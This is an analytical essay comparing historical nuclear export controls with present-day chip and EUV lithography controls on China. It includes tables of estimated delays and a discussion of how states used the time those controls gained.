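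The political scientist Robert Trager told CyberScoop that the Soviet and Chinese bombs made him sceptical of "grand visions for what export restrictions can do". Both countries are suitable precedents in size, and other states' refusal to supply them probably delayed either one by three years at most. But a large state can build a first bomb whatever the cost, because it needs only a few kilograms of material. It is much harder to ignore cost when making a million good chips every year.

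Chip controls are also more expensive for the countries that impose them. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, observe that a supplier can sell a country reactors and fuel while refusing it enrichment and reprocessing technology. Peaceful and dangerous AI can't be separated in this way, so every refusal of chips also blocks ordinary business.

### Is an EUV machine more like a reprocessing plant or a centrifuge?

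Some denied nuclear goods were much harder to replace than others. Pakistani engineers soon copied the inverters that Britain refused to sell them, but rotors, bellows and special metals caused more trouble for Pakistan, Libya and Iran. Complete plants seem to have been the most valuable goods to withhold, since the CIA thought Pakistan might need five years to build even a crude substitute for the French reprocessing plant.

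An EUV machine resembles a reprocessing plant more than Kemp's simple centrifuge. It is large and conspicuous, and its maker's government can stop the sale, as France stopped the sale of a reprocessing plant to Pakistan in 1978. Fifteen people in a workshop could develop a basic centrifuge, but an EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers, according to the AI Futures Project. A centrifuge plant can also start small and add machines, whereas an EUV machine with one bad mirror prints nothing useful. CSIS thinks Chinese chipmakers might be at or near parity with the world's leaders if they had EUV machines.

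The historical record contradicts part of this reading, because reprocessing turned out to be easier than enrichment. Sagan reproduces figures from a 2005 study by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory:

| Technology | Countries interested | Countries that succeeded in production | Average time to a pilot plant | Average time to production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
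| Reprocessing | 19 | 13 | 6 years | 10 years |
| Centrifuge enrichment | 18 | 7 | 8 years | 14 years |

North Korea, one of the poorest states to try, had its own medium-sized reprocessing plant working in 1989. Braun and Chyba say the country is thought to have built its reactors from published information about a 1950s British design. If EUV machines were only as hard to replace as reprocessing plants, China should be able to replace them within about ten years.

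Sagan objects that these averages mix industrial countries with poor ones and ignore how export controls tightened over time. A country that didn't reach production may also have stopped by choice. The centrifuge average of 14 years is much longer than Kemp's 25 months partly because it counts the time until a plant makes material in quantity. Thirteen countries managed reprocessing, whereas only one company has ever sold a commercial EUV machine. The EUV machine resembles the French plant in size and visibility but is much harder to build than either the plant or the centrifuge.

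The two cases are more alike in how the buyers responded. Pakistan lost the French plant and made its first bomb from uranium, so the refusal did not delay that bomb. China could not buy EUV machines and made its first 7 nm chips by multi-patterning, with little or no delay. But a uranium bomb was good enough for Pakistan's purpose, whereas multi-patterning gets more expensive with each generation of chips.

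Stolen information may not help China as much as its rivals fear. According to the AI Futures Project, Chinese hackers have broken into ASML and related institutions several times. Iran had centrifuge drawings for nineteen years before it enriched uranium in a full cascade. China has much better engineers and more money than Iran had, but ASML's machines are harder to copy than centrifuges.

### The estimates side by side

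The table lists the estimates for bombs and chips. Most are delays, one is a lag, and the last three are only dates by which something may happen.

| Target and item withheld | Milestone | Estimate | Kind of number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union: uranium ore | First atomic test | 0–1 year | Delay |
| China: Soviet engineers and a sample bomb | First atomic test | 1–3 years | Delay |
| France: large computers | First hydrogen bomb test | 0–1 year | Delay |
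| Pakistan: centrifuge parts | Enough enriched uranium for a bomb | About 2 years | Delay |
| Pakistan: French plant | Domestic reprocessing | About 5 years | Delay |
| Iraq: centrifuge technology | First bomb, never built | 0–6 years | Hypothetical delay |
| Iraq: Brazilian uranium | One bomb's worth of material, at full output | 1–2 years | Hypothetical delay |
| Iran: Russian centrifuge plant | Large-scale enrichment | 0–8 years | Delay |
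| SMIC: chipmaking tools | First 7 nm chip | 0–2 years | Delay |
| SMIC: EUV and other tools | Chips as dense as TSMC's first 5 nm | At least 2 years | Delay, still growing |
| Huawei: TSMC's factories | Phone processor of the 3 nm generation | At least 2–3 years | Delay, still growing |
| China: EUV machines | 5 nm chips made with EUV | 9–15 years | Forecast delay |
| Chinese laboratories: AI chips | Matching a given American model | 2–4 months | Delay |
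| Chinese laboratories: all causes | Matching a given American model | 4–8 months | Lag |
| China: immersion machines | High-volume production of domestic machines | 2028–2031 | Date, UBS |
| China: immersion machines | 7 nm chips in commercial quantity from domestic machines | 2032–2038 | Date, AI Futures Project |
| China: EUV machines | Chips of 5 nm and below in commercial quantity from domestic machines | 2037–2044 | Date, AI Futures Project |

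The fairest comparison is between first successes, so SMIC's first 7 nm chip should be compared with the first Soviet, Chinese and French nuclear tests. Supply controls delayed each of the four by an estimated zero to three years. In each case, a large country with good scientists needed the technology to work only once or in small numbers.

Pakistan's enrichment and reprocessing can be compared with SMIC's progress towards 5 nm, because both required a plant that ran steadily. The chip delay is already as long as Williamson's two-year estimate and has not ended. The delay of nine to fifteen years for EUV is longer than every nuclear estimate, but it is a forecast that depends on a guess about how fast China can follow ASML.

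The table has no nuclear counterpart to the estimates for AI models. The dates also cannot be compared with the delays until someone subtracts the date at which China would have reached the same point without controls. For domestic lithography machines, the difference might be negative, because the controls may have sped up their development.

### What states did with the time they gained

No known nuclear programme ended because of delay alone. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years, and in 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international body control of uranium and all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union refused. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work is included in Hatz's review, conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

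In Pakistan's case, the United States wasted much of the time it had gained. It cut off aid in 1979 because of the enrichment plant at Kahuta, then restored it in 1981 because it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. American officials were still blocking shipments to the plant in those years, when Williamson's 300 démarches were made, but their government was giving up its main means of pressure.

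In other cases, governments combined refusals to supply with something the other side wanted or feared. South Korea gave up its project under pressure from an ally it depended on. Libya renounced nuclear weapons after nine months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, which seized its centrifuge parts during the talks. Kemp told MIT News that most countries able to build a bomb had not built one. He thought the best explanation was probably their good relations with the United States and other opponents of proliferation.

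North Korea shows what can happen when an agreement stops a programme without dismantling it. The 1994 deal froze its plutonium production for eight years, according to Braun and Chyba, but left 8,000 used fuel rods in storage, enough for perhaps six bombs. During the freeze, North Korea turned to Pakistan for centrifuges. In December 2002 it expelled the inspectors, and by early 2004 its scientists said they had reprocessed all the rods. It tested a bomb in 2006.

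Suppliers also improved the controls after setbacks. After Iraq's secret programme was discovered, the NSG added dual-use goods to its lists and the IAEA gained stronger inspection powers. Carl Robichaud of the grant-making adviser Longview Philanthropy told CyberScoop that the nuclear system "started off really weak" and got better over time.

Those efforts took months or years. Chip controls add only two to four months to the time a Chinese laboratory needs to match a new American model. That may be long enough to fix software flaws that the model can find, but the talks with Libya alone took longer than that. Sastry and colleagues want societies to use the time to prepare for powerful AI eventually becoming widespread. AI Frontiers suggests that the leader could instead use it to invest in extending its lead or to win more of the market.

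The slower controls on chipmaking leave more room for diplomacy. China may depend on foreign lithography machines until the 2030s, and during that time the United States and its allies could offer it access to chips in return for safeguards, as the Secure Chips Agreement proposes. The Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan suggests Beijing would refuse if the terms seemed designed to keep it dependent.
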